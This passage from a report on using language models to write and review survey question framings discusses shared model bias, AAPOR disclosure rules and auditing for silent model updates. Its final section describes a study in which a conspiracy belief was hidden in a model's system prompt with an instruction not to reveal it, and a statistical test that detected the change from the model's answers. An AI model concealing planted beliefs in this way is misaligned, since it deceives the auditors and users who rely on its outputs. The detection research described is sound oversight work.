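Metheney and Yehle included a category for leading or biasing questions, and GPT-4 raised that problem 15 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5. It came up most with items that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, such as "The only acceptable religion is my religion". A model may therefore catch the agree/disagree format that several human writers in this field have used. But GPT-4 also raised the problem more often where the human reviewer saw none, and a model can notice a loaded form without noticing which side the framing favours. None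 of the QAS-99 questions is about political slant.

A reviewer that shares the writer's lean may miss it. Suppose both treat 0.7 as neutral on the earlier scale from 0 (privacy) to 1 (reporting), and the reviewer flags any draft more than 0.15 away from it. The reviewer passes a draft at 0.7 and flags a fair draft at 0.5 as biased towards privacy, so a designer who follows its advice makes the set worse.

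Using a second company's model may not solve this. GPT-4 and Claude agreed with each other on 83% of the checklist decisions, more than either agreed with any human reviewer. Some of that agreement is because both flagged relatively little, but it also fits the evidence that different models make similar errors. Rothschild and colleagues warn against "LLMs all the way down", where models both produce and judge the work, and cite evidence that models prefer text written by models.

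Models are still useful for finding faults of form, merging paraphrases and suggesting problems for a person to consider. Before trusting a model to detect slant, a designer could test it on framings that a split-sample test has already shown to favour one side or the other. If the model misses 10% of the framings that favour reporting and 40% of those that favour privacy, its review is biased towards privacy.

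### What the polling profession requires

Rothschild and colleagues, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), rank the risk of using AI to write questions as "comparatively low", below that of using it to interview people, simulate respondents or analyse data. They reason that an expert can read and correct a questionnaire before anyone answers it, whereas nobody can review an AI interviewer's follow-up questions before it asks them. But they warn that a researcher who accepts a draft as "good enough" gives the model a lot of discretion, and they recommend expert review, interviews about how people understand the questions, and pretests.

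The task force applies similar reasoning to disclosure. It says researchers should report when AI acted as interviewer, respondent or analyst, what oversight it had and how many humans responded. They generally don't need to report that AI wrote the questions, because readers can inspect the questions.

AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which members amended in June 2026, requires them to disclose AI used in collecting or processing data, including what it was used for and any human validation. Its examples do not include drafting questions. Members must also publish the exact wording of every question whose results they report, with any preceding context likely to influence the answers. A designer who reports results for framing A would therefore have to publish its opening sentence, but not the fact that a model wrote it. The rule may change, since, because of AI,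 AAPOR has replaced its fixed five-year review cycle with more frequent reviews (AAPOR, 2026).

This reasoning is sound for faults that a reader can see, such as a double question or a missing answer option, but much weaker for contested value questions. Kaufman's experts read the full wording and still misjudged its effect. Publishing the wordings also doesn't reveal which considerations the model never raised or which drafts the designer threw away. The task force notes that substituting AI for human judgment in "high‑stakes or value‑laden tasks" raises more substantial concerns, but it makes no exception for such topics in its low ranking for question writing.

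A designer who uses a model to write framings can easily keep its name and version, the prompts, all the drafts and the reasons for rejecting any. Publishing these details would let critics rerun the request and look for what is missing. The task force already recommends reporting the model and prompts for studies in which AI interviews people or analyses data. One argument against requiring such disclosure for framings is that pollsters don't have to disclose the politics of the people who write their questions.

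### Test again when the model changes

A set that passes these tests can stay in use, but its result doesn't show that the next set, from an updated model, would also pass. Developers can change a chatbot without changing its name, for example by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before every conversation.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test that can detect changes in a model from its answers alone. An auditor asks the same questions several times on two dates and turns the answers into embeddings. The auditor then averages the embeddings for each date and measures how similar the two averages are. Next, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers to each question into two random groups and recalculates the similarity. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce groups as different as the real ones, the auditor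 concludes that the model has changed.

The researchers tried this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models, adding a religious outlook or a belief in a political conspiracy theory to the system prompt. They told the model not to state the conspiracy belief and asked it only general political questions. The test correctly classified 95–100% of the cases, including those with nothing added to the prompt.

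The test cannot show which direction a model moved, and earlier work found that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger it. Kröger and Barkett did not try it on retrained models. An auditor who runs it monthly at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. A positive result is best treated as a reason to investigate further.

The designer can save a fixed set of requests, including some worded from each side, and count the framings each version of the model returns. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of drafts that open with safety takes about 350 separately generated drafts from each version, by the same formula as for respondents. The drafts cost very little to generate, so most of the work is labeling them by hand.
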